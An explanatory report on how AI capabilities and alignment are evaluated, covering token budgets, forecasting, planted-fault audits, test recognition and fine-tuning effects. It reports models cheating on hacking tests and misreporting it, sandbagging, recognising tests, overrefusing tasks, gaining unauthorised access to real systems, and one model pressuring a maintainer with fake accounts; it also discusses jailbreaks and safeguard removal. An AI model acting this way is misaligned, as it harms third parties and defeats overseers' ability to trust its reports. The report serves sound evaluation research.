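AISI summarises a model's hacking ability as an 80% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. It estimates that current frontier models have a horizon of roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million.

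Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model whose horizon reaches 8 hours. If it tests such a model with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, it will measure a horizon well below 8 hours and release the model without the safeguards. With 50 million tokens, the same model's horizon is well above 8 hours. If the horizon grows as a power of the budget between these two points, it reaches 8 hours at about 21 million tokens.

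The developer should choose between the two results based on what an attacker would spend. In AISI's study with Irregular, attempts with a 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Almost any attacker can afford that, so the developer should use the 14-hour figure and add the safeguards.

The estimates are also uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon on software tasks at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's horizon uses a 50% success rate, so the figure isn't comparable with AISI's, but the decision problem is the same. An interval that wide can't show that a model is below the 8-hour threshold. A cautious developer would treat the threshold as crossed unless the whole interval lies below it.

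The token budget also affects forecasts. At 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had estimated that horizons on its hacking tasks were doubling every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. If that difference applied to the earlier estimate, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months.

A tight token cap can keep a nearly saturated test useful for ranking models. METR cites an AISI finding that, without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

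### Deciding whether a curve has flattened

McFadyen and colleagues use a simple rule based on the last doubling of the budget. If *y* is the score and "cap" is the largest budget,

slope at the cap = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

The numerator is the share of attempts that first succeeded in the second half of the budget. Dividing by log₁₀ 2, which is about 0.30, converts the gain from one doubling of the budget into the gain from a tenfold increase. They call the remaining growth weak if the slope is below 1 percentage point.

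By this rule, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens on TerminalBench, as were all ten models tested on AISI's short hacking tasks at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six models' curves had flattened within the typical budget of 16,000 tokens. Curves can flatten at very different levels of ability. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off because it got stuck early in the attack, while the much newer Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps.

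The rule is sensitive to chance. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, one late success gives a slope of 0.7, which counts as flat, but two give 1.3, which counts as still rising. FrontierMath has only 12 problems, so each model gets 60 attempts per feedback condition and one late success gives a slope of 5.5. Even with no late successes, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the true share of late successes at about 5%, or a slope of about 16. A curve based on so few attempts can look flat even when the model would gain a lot from a larger budget.

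Curves can also flatten because of how the evaluator runs the test. McFadyen and colleagues ended an attempt when the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. Without feedback, between 92% and 100% of attempts on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended this way, so only a few used the full token budget. On TerminalBench, where every curve was still rising, over a third of the attempts without feedback ran out of tokens.

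On HealthBench, allowing more tokens for one long attempt gained almost nothing, but when McFadyen and colleagues divided the budget among ten separate attempts and counted the best, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%. They counted an answer as a success if it beat the median score. Only someone who can recognise the best answer can benefit from this gain. A doctor might be able to, but a patient with ten conflicting answers probably could not.

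An evaluator can combine these checks as follows:

1. Set the largest budget by estimating what a capable attacker or customer would spend, and tell the model what its budget is. METR points out that an agent may work differently if it expects to have a day instead of a week.
2. Record when each attempt first succeeds and how each failed attempt ends.
3. Calculate the slope at the cap, with a confidence interval for the share of late successes.
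4. If many failed attempts ran out of tokens, treat the curve as unfinished, whatever the slope.
5. If most ended for another reason, such as a time limit or a repeated answer, change that rule or divide the budget among several attempts, and test again.
6. Check the hardest tasks separately, because a flat average can conceal a first success on a dangerous one.
7. Describe the curve as flat only if the upper end of the interval is also low. Otherwise, report the score as a lower bound at the stated budget.

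If the evaluator can't test with a larger token budget, a rough projection is better than assuming that success stops rising at the largest budget tested. AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate on its hacking tasks by about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. It gains about 5.4 points per doubling, so it might reach 35% at 100 million. AISI is still developing methods for such forecasts, and the linear trend can't continue past 100%.

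### What a success costs

Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. With a very small budget almost nothing succeeds, so each success is expensive. Increasing the budget lowers the cost per success at first, but eventually raises it because the evaluator is paying to prolong attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. AISI and Irregular both found this U-shaped curve on their difficult tasks.

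Here is a hypothetical example with 100 attempts at each budget:

| Budget per attempt | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tokens | $100 | 2 | $50 |
| 20 million tokens | $350 | 14 | $25 |
| 50 million tokens | $800 | 20 | $40 |

AISI suggests using the lowest point of the curve to choose a budget, which would be 20 million tokens in this example. That is sensible for a business deciding how long to let an agent work, but risky for a safety test. Going from 20 to 50 million tokens brings six more successes for an extra $450, or $75 each. An attacker who expects to steal thousands of dollars would pay that. The evaluator should therefore keep raising the token budget until the next success would cost more than it is worth to the attacker.

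Most evaluators can afford this. At $10 an attempt, running each of the 71 short hacking tasks in McFadyen and colleagues' study five times would cost about $3,550 per model.

METR's July 2026 survey describes other measures that account for spending. Several need a second curve showing how people's results improve as they spend more.

| Measure | What it reports | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Score at the plateau | The score once more spending adds little | The curve never flattens |
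| Expenditure at a fixed score | The least spending that reaches a chosen score | The model never reaches that score |
| Returns to expenditure | How fast the score rises with spending | The curve has no regular shape |
| Expenditure horizon | The largest budget at which the model does at least as well as people with the same money | The model does better at every budget |
| Human-relative cost | What people spend to reach a chosen score, divided by what the model spends | People or the model cannot reach that score |

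For questions about misuse, the most useful measure is probably the amount of money needed to reach a fixed score, because it estimates what an attack would cost. That estimate goes out of date quickly. If the price fell 13-fold a year, the rate Roodman estimated for ordinary benchmarks, an attack that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 a year from now.

METR tested the expenditure horizon on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, human contributors needed about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, labour that METR valued at roughly $2,500. Six AI models then worked on a highly optimised version of the program, with up to $10,000 per run. Their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but METR found only noise when it measured their results again. GPT-5.5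 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

The horizon depends directly on METR's estimate of the human cost, which METR considers very uncertain. If people actually need half as much money for each 1%, the models fall behind them at a smaller budget. Few other benchmarks provide the necessary human data. METR (2026) found that most of those that test agents on improving AI training have either no human baseline or only one, taken after 8 or 40 hours.

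### Predicting a model before testing it

Developers want to know what their next model will be able to do before they have it, so that they can prepare the right tests. They can predict this by extending a trend from earlier models. Most such trends start from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best score that developers can realistically achieve with a given amount of pretraining compute. The paper uses results from about 7,000 model versions on six benchmarks. For each amount of compute, it estimates the score that 98% of models do not exceed, called the capability boundary. It uses the 98% level instead of the maximum so that a few outliers do not determine the estimate.

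The boundary is a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve:

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + βz))

Here *z* is the base-10 logarithm of the number of computing operations in pretraining, *y*₀ is the lowest score on the curve and *L* is the curve's total rise. Together, *a* and *β* determine where the curve rises and how steeply. Suppose the curve runs from 10% to 70% and is halfway up at 10²³ operations, with *β* = 2. The boundary is then 40% at 10²³ operations, 63% at 10²⁴ and 69% at 10²⁵. The first tenfold increase in computing adds 23 percentage points and the second adds 6.

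The method was tested by fitting the curve to models from one period and checking it against models from the next. If the boundary is right, 2% of the newer models should score above it. The actual share differed from 2% by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute. These figures measure error in the share of models above the boundary, not in predictions of individual models' scores.

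The method was accurate on four of the six benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and science. On mathematics, predictions from older models were too low because the boundary kept rising as newer models got more out of the same amount of computing. The test covered only amounts of computing that appeared in both periods, so it provides no direct evidence about a model larger than all its predecessors, which is where a developer would most want a prediction.

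Developers also track loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word fragment that came next. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives losses, measured on the company's own code, of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major results in mathematics. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct fragment, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%.

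*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis of 13 OpenAI models, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. Extending the old trend for nine months would have predicted a fall of 0.017, compared with 0.117 at the new rate. That difference of 0.1 is larger than the gap in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

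The acceleration has several possible explanations. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and in smaller part to AI automating the work. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of improvements at once. If so, the fast rate may not last. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports a worry that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact, partly because OpenAI changed how it divides text into fragments. But that change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it can't by itself explain a break in 2026. Whichever explanation is right, nothing in the old trend indicated that a break was coming.

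Even a correct forecast of loss would leave out much of what determines a model's abilities. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports the figures behind this argument in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than all three, 0.876, but scored only 137.

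Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) directly examined capability trends and found a similar break. Three of its four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models such as o1 and o3. A forecaster who relied on earlier models would have missed the acceleration too.

OpenAI acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. It expects other major abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be, and it says current tests may not cover them. At the recent rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. A developer can use such a forecast to decide when to have new tests ready, but it still has to run them to find out what the model can do.

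### How evaluators improve with practice

Evaluators also get better with practice, and a buyer choosing between two methods might reasonably prefer the one that will become cheaper. Manufacturers describe this effect with an experience curve, which assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units doubles. Applied to evaluations, the formula is

Cₙ = C₁ × n^(−b), where b = −log₂(1 − r)

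*C*₁ is the cost of the first evaluation, *Cₙ* is the cost of the *n*th, and *r* is the saving per doubling.

Suppose uplift trials become 20% cheaper each time the total number of trials conducted doubles. The eighth trial comes after three doublings, so it costs 0.8³, or 51%, of the first. If the first cost $1.9 million, like Hong and colleagues' trial, the eighth would cost about $970,000. All eight together would cost about $10.2 million, compared with $15.2 million if the cost per trial stayed the same.

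The savings from repeating trials would come slowly. With a trial every six months, as METR proposes, the eighth starts three and a half years after the first. A team that runs a benchmark every month reaches its eighth run in seven months. Part of a trial's cost may not fall at all, since each new group of novices still needs weeks in the laboratory. If half the cost is fixed in this way and the other half follows the learning curve, the eighth trial costs 76% of the first.

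Evaluators report many lessons, usually about the quality of their results. AISI used to estimate hacking horizons with a token budget of 2.5 million. It now tests frontier models at several budgets, with very large ones for the hardest tasks, and is trying to define the smallest budget at which a result is informative. The new approach makes its evaluations more accurate but also more expensive, so anyone judging AISI by a graph of its spending would wrongly conclude that it was getting worse at evaluation.

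METR's *Notes* contain similar examples. METR found that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that recent AI agents wrote and that passed the automatic checks of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. An evaluator who knows this can interpret a high score more carefully, but must also pay for human review.

Some of what evaluators learn goes out of date, whereas an experience curve assumes that old skills keep their value. In November 2026, METR researchers used AI agents to explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds apart. Often the model notices that its surroundings look fake or that a task is a trap. A team with years of practice building such traps may have to learn new ways to hide them.

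Nobody appears to have published a measured learning rate for AI evaluation. The closest evidence is the time Kapoor and colleagues saved on setting up benchmarks after writing shared software. That is a single before-and-after comparison, and it measures the benefit of a tool more than that of practice. The 20% in the example above is therefore an assumption, not a sound basis for a developer's budget.

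A team could measure its own rate by counting the staff hours it spends each time it repeats an evaluation. Hours are better than dollars because falling computing prices would look like learning. If the first evaluation takes 1,000 hours and the fourth takes 700, the time has fallen by 30% over two doublings, or about 16% per doubling. The team should keep the tasks and required checks the same, since it could also save hours by reading fewer of the model's transcripts.

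## Trying the methods on models with known faults

Saving hours on an evaluation helps only if the evaluation still finds faults. The most direct way to check is to try it on models with known faults. Researchers train some models to misbehave in a particular way, mix them with sound ones, and give them all to evaluators who don't know which are which. They then measure the share of faulty models each method flags (its detection rate) and the share of sound models it flags by mistake (its false-alarm rate). As with red teams, a comparison needs both figures.

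### Two methods and a rare fault

Here is an example with invented rates. Method A flags 90% of faulty models and 20% of sound ones. Method B flags only 60% of faulty models, but just 2% of sound ones. If *π* is the share of models with the fault, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

Suppose 50 models in 1,000 are faulty. Method A flags 45 of them along with 190 sound models, so only 19% of its alarms are real. Method B flags 30 of them along with 19 sound models, so 61% of its alarms are real. The rarer the fault, the worse Method A looks:

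| Faulty models per 1,000 | Alarms from A (share real) | Alarms from B (share real) | Extra alarms from A for each extra fault it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 550 (82%) | 310 (97%) | 1.6 |
| 50 | 235 (19%) | 49 (61%) | 12.4 |
| 5 | about 204 (2%) | about 23 (13%) | 120 |

The last column gives the break-even point. When 5 models in 1,000 are faulty, Method A is worth using only if missing a faulty model is worse than investigating 120 alarms. For most faults it isn't, so Method B is better. Method A may still be the right choice for a fault that could cause a catastrophe, provided that staff investigate every alarm, but they may stop doing so when 98% of the alarms are false.

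A pass under Method A is also more reliable. If 50 of every 1,000 models are faulty, a model that passes Method A has a 0.7% chance of being faulty, compared with 2.1% for a model that passes Method B.

Measuring a false-alarm rate requires more sound models than researchers usually train. In a trial with ten sound models, Method A has an 11% chance of flagging none of them, and would then look better than Method B in every respect. By the rule of three, showing that a method's false-alarm rate is below 2% requires testing it on about 150 sound models without a false alarm.

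### Auditing 56 faulty models

Most studies of this kind have used only a handful of models, but in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included agreeing with users who are wrong, inventing citations about AI safety, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Further training made the models much less likely to admit to their behaviour.

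The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if another AI model judged at least one guess correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model with each of 13 sets of tools, some of which appear below.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Successful audits |
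|---|---|---|
| None | Conversation | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | Control of the raw input | 58.0% |
| User-turn sampling, scaffolded | Control of the raw input | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | Control of the raw input | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | Control of the raw input | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Records from Petri, an automated auditor | Conversation | 30.9% |
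| Honesty steering | Internal activity | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text instead of answering a question. In user-turn sampling, it writes what a user might say next. In prefilling, the auditor chooses the first words of the model's reply. The scaffolded versions use a second AI model to write many varied prompts and return all the results to the auditor. Without that help, the auditor often ignored its tools. In two thirds of the audits where plain text completion was available, the auditor never used it.

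The auditor rarely found the behaviour of the model that praised Anthropic researchers through chat, and no tool that examined internal activity helped. Scaffolded user-turn sampling helped because the model wrote messages from imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then posed as employees of different companies, noticed the favouritism, and succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on the training method.

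Tools that examine a model's internal activity did worse than the scaffolded ones. Sheshadri and colleagues do report one striking success for sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into patterns people can interpret. On a model biased against AI regulation, sparse autoencoders raised the number of successful audits from 1 to 8 out of 16. But scaffolded text completion found the bias 15 times, and the model was one of 12 that the researchers had used to develop their tools.

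An average can also hide that two methods find different faults. Petri's records lowered the auditor's overall success rate, but with them it caught models that agree with mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 through chat alone. On models that withhold information to protect animals, the records reduced its successes from 60 audits to 37. A developer who has the budget for both methods should run them separately, because the auditor tended to rely on Petri's records and ask fewer questions.

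These results can't show how often an auditor would report a fault in a model that has none, because all 56 models had a fault. The scoring also counts an auditor as successful if it makes one right guess and nine wrong ones, although a developer who received that list would have to investigate all ten. Honesty steering, which alters a model's internal activity to make it more truthful, led to wrong guesses of this kind. The altered models often produced false confessions, which the auditor wasted time investigating.

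AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* compared ten ways of detecting deliberate underperformance, using models with and without this fault. It found training-based elicitation the most dependable, though prone to false alarms.

### Planted faults and natural ones

The main weakness of these comparisons is that a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than one that develops by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect theirs are easier to find, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small, recognisable part of a model's internal activity, while a natural fault might be more spread out. AISI suspects that deliberate underperformance may be easier to find when it develops naturally, because a model that decided to underperform would probably have to reason about when and how to do it, and could reveal what it was doing.

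The ranking of methods in *AuditBench* depended on how the faults were planted, so researchers can't trust it as they could if planted faults were easier for every method by the same amount. Some models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from sample conversations demonstrating it. Sheshadri and colleagues also used two ways of training models not to confess, one of which worked better. On the easiest combination, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on average, and tools that examine internal activity improved on chat. On the hardest, audits succeeded 22.2% of the time, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

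Varying the training in this way is the best remedy so far. Nobody knows which combination most resembles the faults of a future frontier model, so a buyer should give more weight to a method that does fairly well on every combination than to one that does very well on the easiest.

Evaluators can also test a method on natural faults that are already known. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic later searched a much larger set of records and found all four again. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a search that detects only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. All four also had the same cause, a misconfigured connection to the internet. And known faults are a biased sample, since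 they include only those that people managed to find.

### Models that recognise the test

A trial with planted faults measures how well evaluators find misbehaviour that the model shows, or could show, during a test. A real model may behave differently because it recognises the test. One might expect it to behave better when it thinks it is being watched, which would make it look safer than it is.

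OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports the opposite result. Models that did a lot of "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. OpenAI's experiments suggest that this depends partly on what a model believes the test is for. For example, a model that thinks its hacking skill is being tested might treat a warning as another obstacle. Evaluators therefore can't correct for test recognition by assuming that real behaviour is always worse. OpenAI also found that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so such a test can be useful for ranking models even when its rates don't match those in real use.

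AISI faced this problem after an incident in July 2026. It had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

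Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. They may be better behaved, or they may have held back because they suspected a test. An evaluator could compare the attack rate in runs where the model mentions a test with the rate in the other runs. If the newer models also attacked less than older ones in runs where they mentioned no test, that would suggest that they are better behaved, but would not prove it, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

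Alignment audits are affected most when a model recognises a test, because they measure what the model chooses to do. Replaying real conversations makes a test harder to recognise, but OpenAI warns that the replay can still be recognisable when software has to invent the responses of the model's tools. Exams and hacking tasks are affected less, unless the model fails on purpose. An uplift trial contains fewer signs of a test because the model talks to real novices about real work.

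A model can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the systems it broke into were real.

### Models that cheat

Success on a task normally proves that a model can do it, but not if the model cheated. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. In AISI's hacking tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. Some models instead searched the internet for the solution, attacked the computer they were running on, or probed the testing software for the answer.

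All five models in the study tried to cheat at least some of the time, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its attempts, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The true rates may be higher because the AI monitor AISI used to find cheating may have missed some. AISI found no clear tendency for stronger models to cheat more or less, and thinks the details of a model's training matter more than its ability.

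In the most serious case, AISI had misconfigured a task so that it was impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, and reviewers discover that it cheated on 10 of those 60. Counting the 10 as failures gives a score of 50%, but the model might have been able to solve some of them without cheating. The evaluator can report a range of 50% to 60%, or rerun the 10 tasks with the loophole closed. Rerunning them is better for a safety decision, because counting them as failures could make a dangerous model look weak.

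Automatically scored agent tasks are the most vulnerable to cheating, especially when the model has internet access. AISI mentions that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model has little opportunity to cheat on a closed-book exam with private questions or in an uplift trial scored by counting living cells.

Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable check. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not consistently admit to the attempts, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their chains of thought often didn't mention the cheating either, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

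### Reading the transcripts

The better check is to read the transcript, the full record of what the model wrote, which tools it used and what they returned. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes, and says that to its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated its published results. That is reassuring about crude cheating, but reviewers could have missed subtler cheating.

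Evaluators can also use transcripts to spot when a test has made a model look too weak. AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each attempted 71 hacking tasks ten times. Staff first read a sample of failures to see what went wrong. They then searched the whole set for telltale phrases and measured features such as transcript length and how often the model used its tools.

Around 30% of one model's transcripts were about 800 messages long, and nearly all the model's messages in them were refusals. It usually entered these refusals through the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. These transcripts counted as failures in the pass rate, although the model had never tried the tasks. AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether the model could do them. Three other models tended to give up partway, asking the user for help or saying that the task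 was impossible.

Counting messages takes little effort and would expose this fault in any similar test. Subtler problems need closer reading, and AISI acknowledges that its review had no fixed procedure for that reading. It used an AI model to label messages in a subset of the transcripts and accepted the labels as accurate. As with any AI judge, people should check a sample of the labels, including some from transcripts the model did not flag.

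Anthropic's search for hacking incidents shows the limits of the method. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while assembling material for METR, it discovered another set of transcripts that involved internet access, and found a fourth incident among them, dating from January. The first scan had not included these transcripts, so more careful reading would not have caught the incident.

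Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude reviewed. Apart from the four known incidents, Anthropic found nothing of similar or worse severity. Like Method A in the earlier example, the software raised millions of alarms to avoid missing a handful of real cases. This was practical only because an AI model could review them. The result therefore depends on Claude's ability to recognise misconduct by other versions of Claude, and a blind spot they share could hide an incident.

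### Whether Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk

Outsiders can also treat a developer's whole safety assessment as a method and ask how likely it is to detect a dangerous model. METR did this in October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions.

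Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has not noticed. It gives four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, on deliberately harmful training, on how Anthropic trained the current models, and on its alignment tests. Anthropic takes each argument alone to show only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify "very unlikely", but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. For example, if a model recognises when it is being tested, its alignment test results could be misleading. If earlier models also recognised tests, the argument from experience with them would be weaker too. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

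Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than on Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

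These judgements are consistent, because a conclusion that the risk is low can be correct even if the assessment might have missed a higher risk. METR's agreement also applies only for now, because limited ability will stop being a reason for confidence as models improve.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. A stronger test would be to run Anthropic's entire assessment on a model with a severe planted fault, without telling the assessors about the fault, and see whether they still conclude that the risk is low.

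## Measuring what fine-tuning does to earlier results

Even a thorough assessment applies only to the model that was tested. A language model computes its answers from its parameters, billions of numbers set during training, and changing them may change any of the answers that an evaluation sampled. The model-card template in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) therefore includes a warning that safety findings apply only to one release and one checkpoint (a saved set of parameters), and do not automatically transfer to derivative models. An evaluator may still predict that a derivative will behave like its parent, and recent studies have tested how accurate that prediction is.

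### Four ways to change a model

Full fine-tuning updates every parameter, so in principle it can alter anything the model does. It is also expensive, and many developers train a small adapter instead. They freeze the original parameters and add a few new ones. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a widely used technique, a table of parameters *W* becomes

W + γAB

where *A* and *B* are two much narrower tables and *γ* sets the strength of the change. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *A* has 16 columns and *B* has 16 rows, they hold about 131,000 between them, or 0.8% as many.

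The number of parameters changed in fine-tuning is a poor guide to whether earlier results still hold. In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters to make ten open models refuse harmful requests. The adapters had only about 0.05% as many parameters as the models, yet they cut the average success rate of jailbreaks from 44.5% to 7.6%.

Fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning both change a model's parameters, but in reinforcement learning the model learns from scores on its own answers instead of from examples to copy. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), fine-tuning on examples largely reversed an earlier change to how often models refused, while reinforcement learning left the change in place.

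Merging combines the parameters of two or more models, for instance by averaging them, without further training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes merging two chat models with their versions from before chat training. Their safety scores on a test of toxic text fell to about the level of those earlier versions, while their scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. Results from before the merge would therefore still have been accurate about what the models knew, but not about how they behaved. Merging can also undo damage from fine-tuning, according to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026).

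### Accidental and deliberate changes

Most people who fine-tune a model want it to do a particular job better, such as answering medical questions or writing in Korean. Others want to remove its safeguards, and they usually succeed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Lermen and Rogers-Smith on open models with up to 70 billion parameters, in which fine-tuning to remove safeguards cut the refusal rate for unsafe instructions from 100% to about 1%.

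Some cases fall in between. Fraser and colleagues also cite Betley and others, who trained a model to write insecure code and found that it then misbehaved on unrelated questions.

Evaluators need different evidence for open-weight models and for ordinary adaptation. With an open-weight model, they should assume that a determined person can remove the refusals, and test what the model could do without them. In ordinary adaptation nobody is trying to cause harm, so evaluators need to know how often safety declines by accident, and by how much.

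### The average effect of ordinary fine-tuning

Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, fine-tuned five open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four harmless tasks with 9,000 training examples each. The tasks were sorting news stories by topic, recognising positive and negative opinions, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions. Wang and colleagues then sent the models three sets of harmful requests and had a moderation model judge the answers. The attack success rate, here the share of requests that drew a harmful answer, rose from 32.2% to 39.9% on average.

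| Model | Before | After (average of four tasks) | Change on each task (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6% | 41.9% | +6.5 to +24.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 42.9% | +4.5 to +17.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 51.0% | +5.0 to +19.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 40.2% | −2.6 to +8.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1% | 23.7% | −2.9 to +4.3 |

The three Qwen models account for about 90% of the increase. The effect of a task also depended on the model. Training on news stories raised the rate by 19 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and lowered it by 3 points for GLM-4-9B.

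The direction of change in the average is more trustworthy than its level. Wang and colleagues had a second AI judge mark a sample of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, and it counted 56 successful attacks in 2,400 (2.3%) before fine-tuning and 80 (3.3%) afterwards. The main judge recorded a rise from 31.7% to 42.9%. Both judges found an increase of roughly 35% to 45% relative to the starting rate, but someone who saw only the second judge's results might have thought the fine-tuned model quite safe.

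Behrouzi and colleagues tested ten derivatives that other people had published, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used 1,000 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, for example as role play. The average success rate was 44.5% for the parent models and 53.8% for the derivatives. These rates aren't comparable with Wang and colleagues' because the prompts and judges were different. Wang and colleagues also did the fine-tuning themselves, so they know what caused the change. Behrouzi and colleagues can't be as sure, because the makers of their models may have changed several things at once, but they studied models that people actually share.

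Both papers introduce a method for restoring lost safety, which gave the researchers a reason to prefer settings where fine-tuning reduced safety. Fraser and colleagues, who worked for Canada's National Research Council on behalf of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, had no such method to promote. They fine-tuned two small open models on two collections of everyday questions and answers, and harmful compliance rose substantially in all four combinations of model and dataset.

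To find the cause, they also had one of the models answer the training questions itself, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. If the mechanics of fine-tuning caused the damage, this should have done about as much as training on the original answers. It did much less, so most of the damage seems to come from new content or a new style of answer, even when nothing in the data is harmful.

### Predicting one derivative from another

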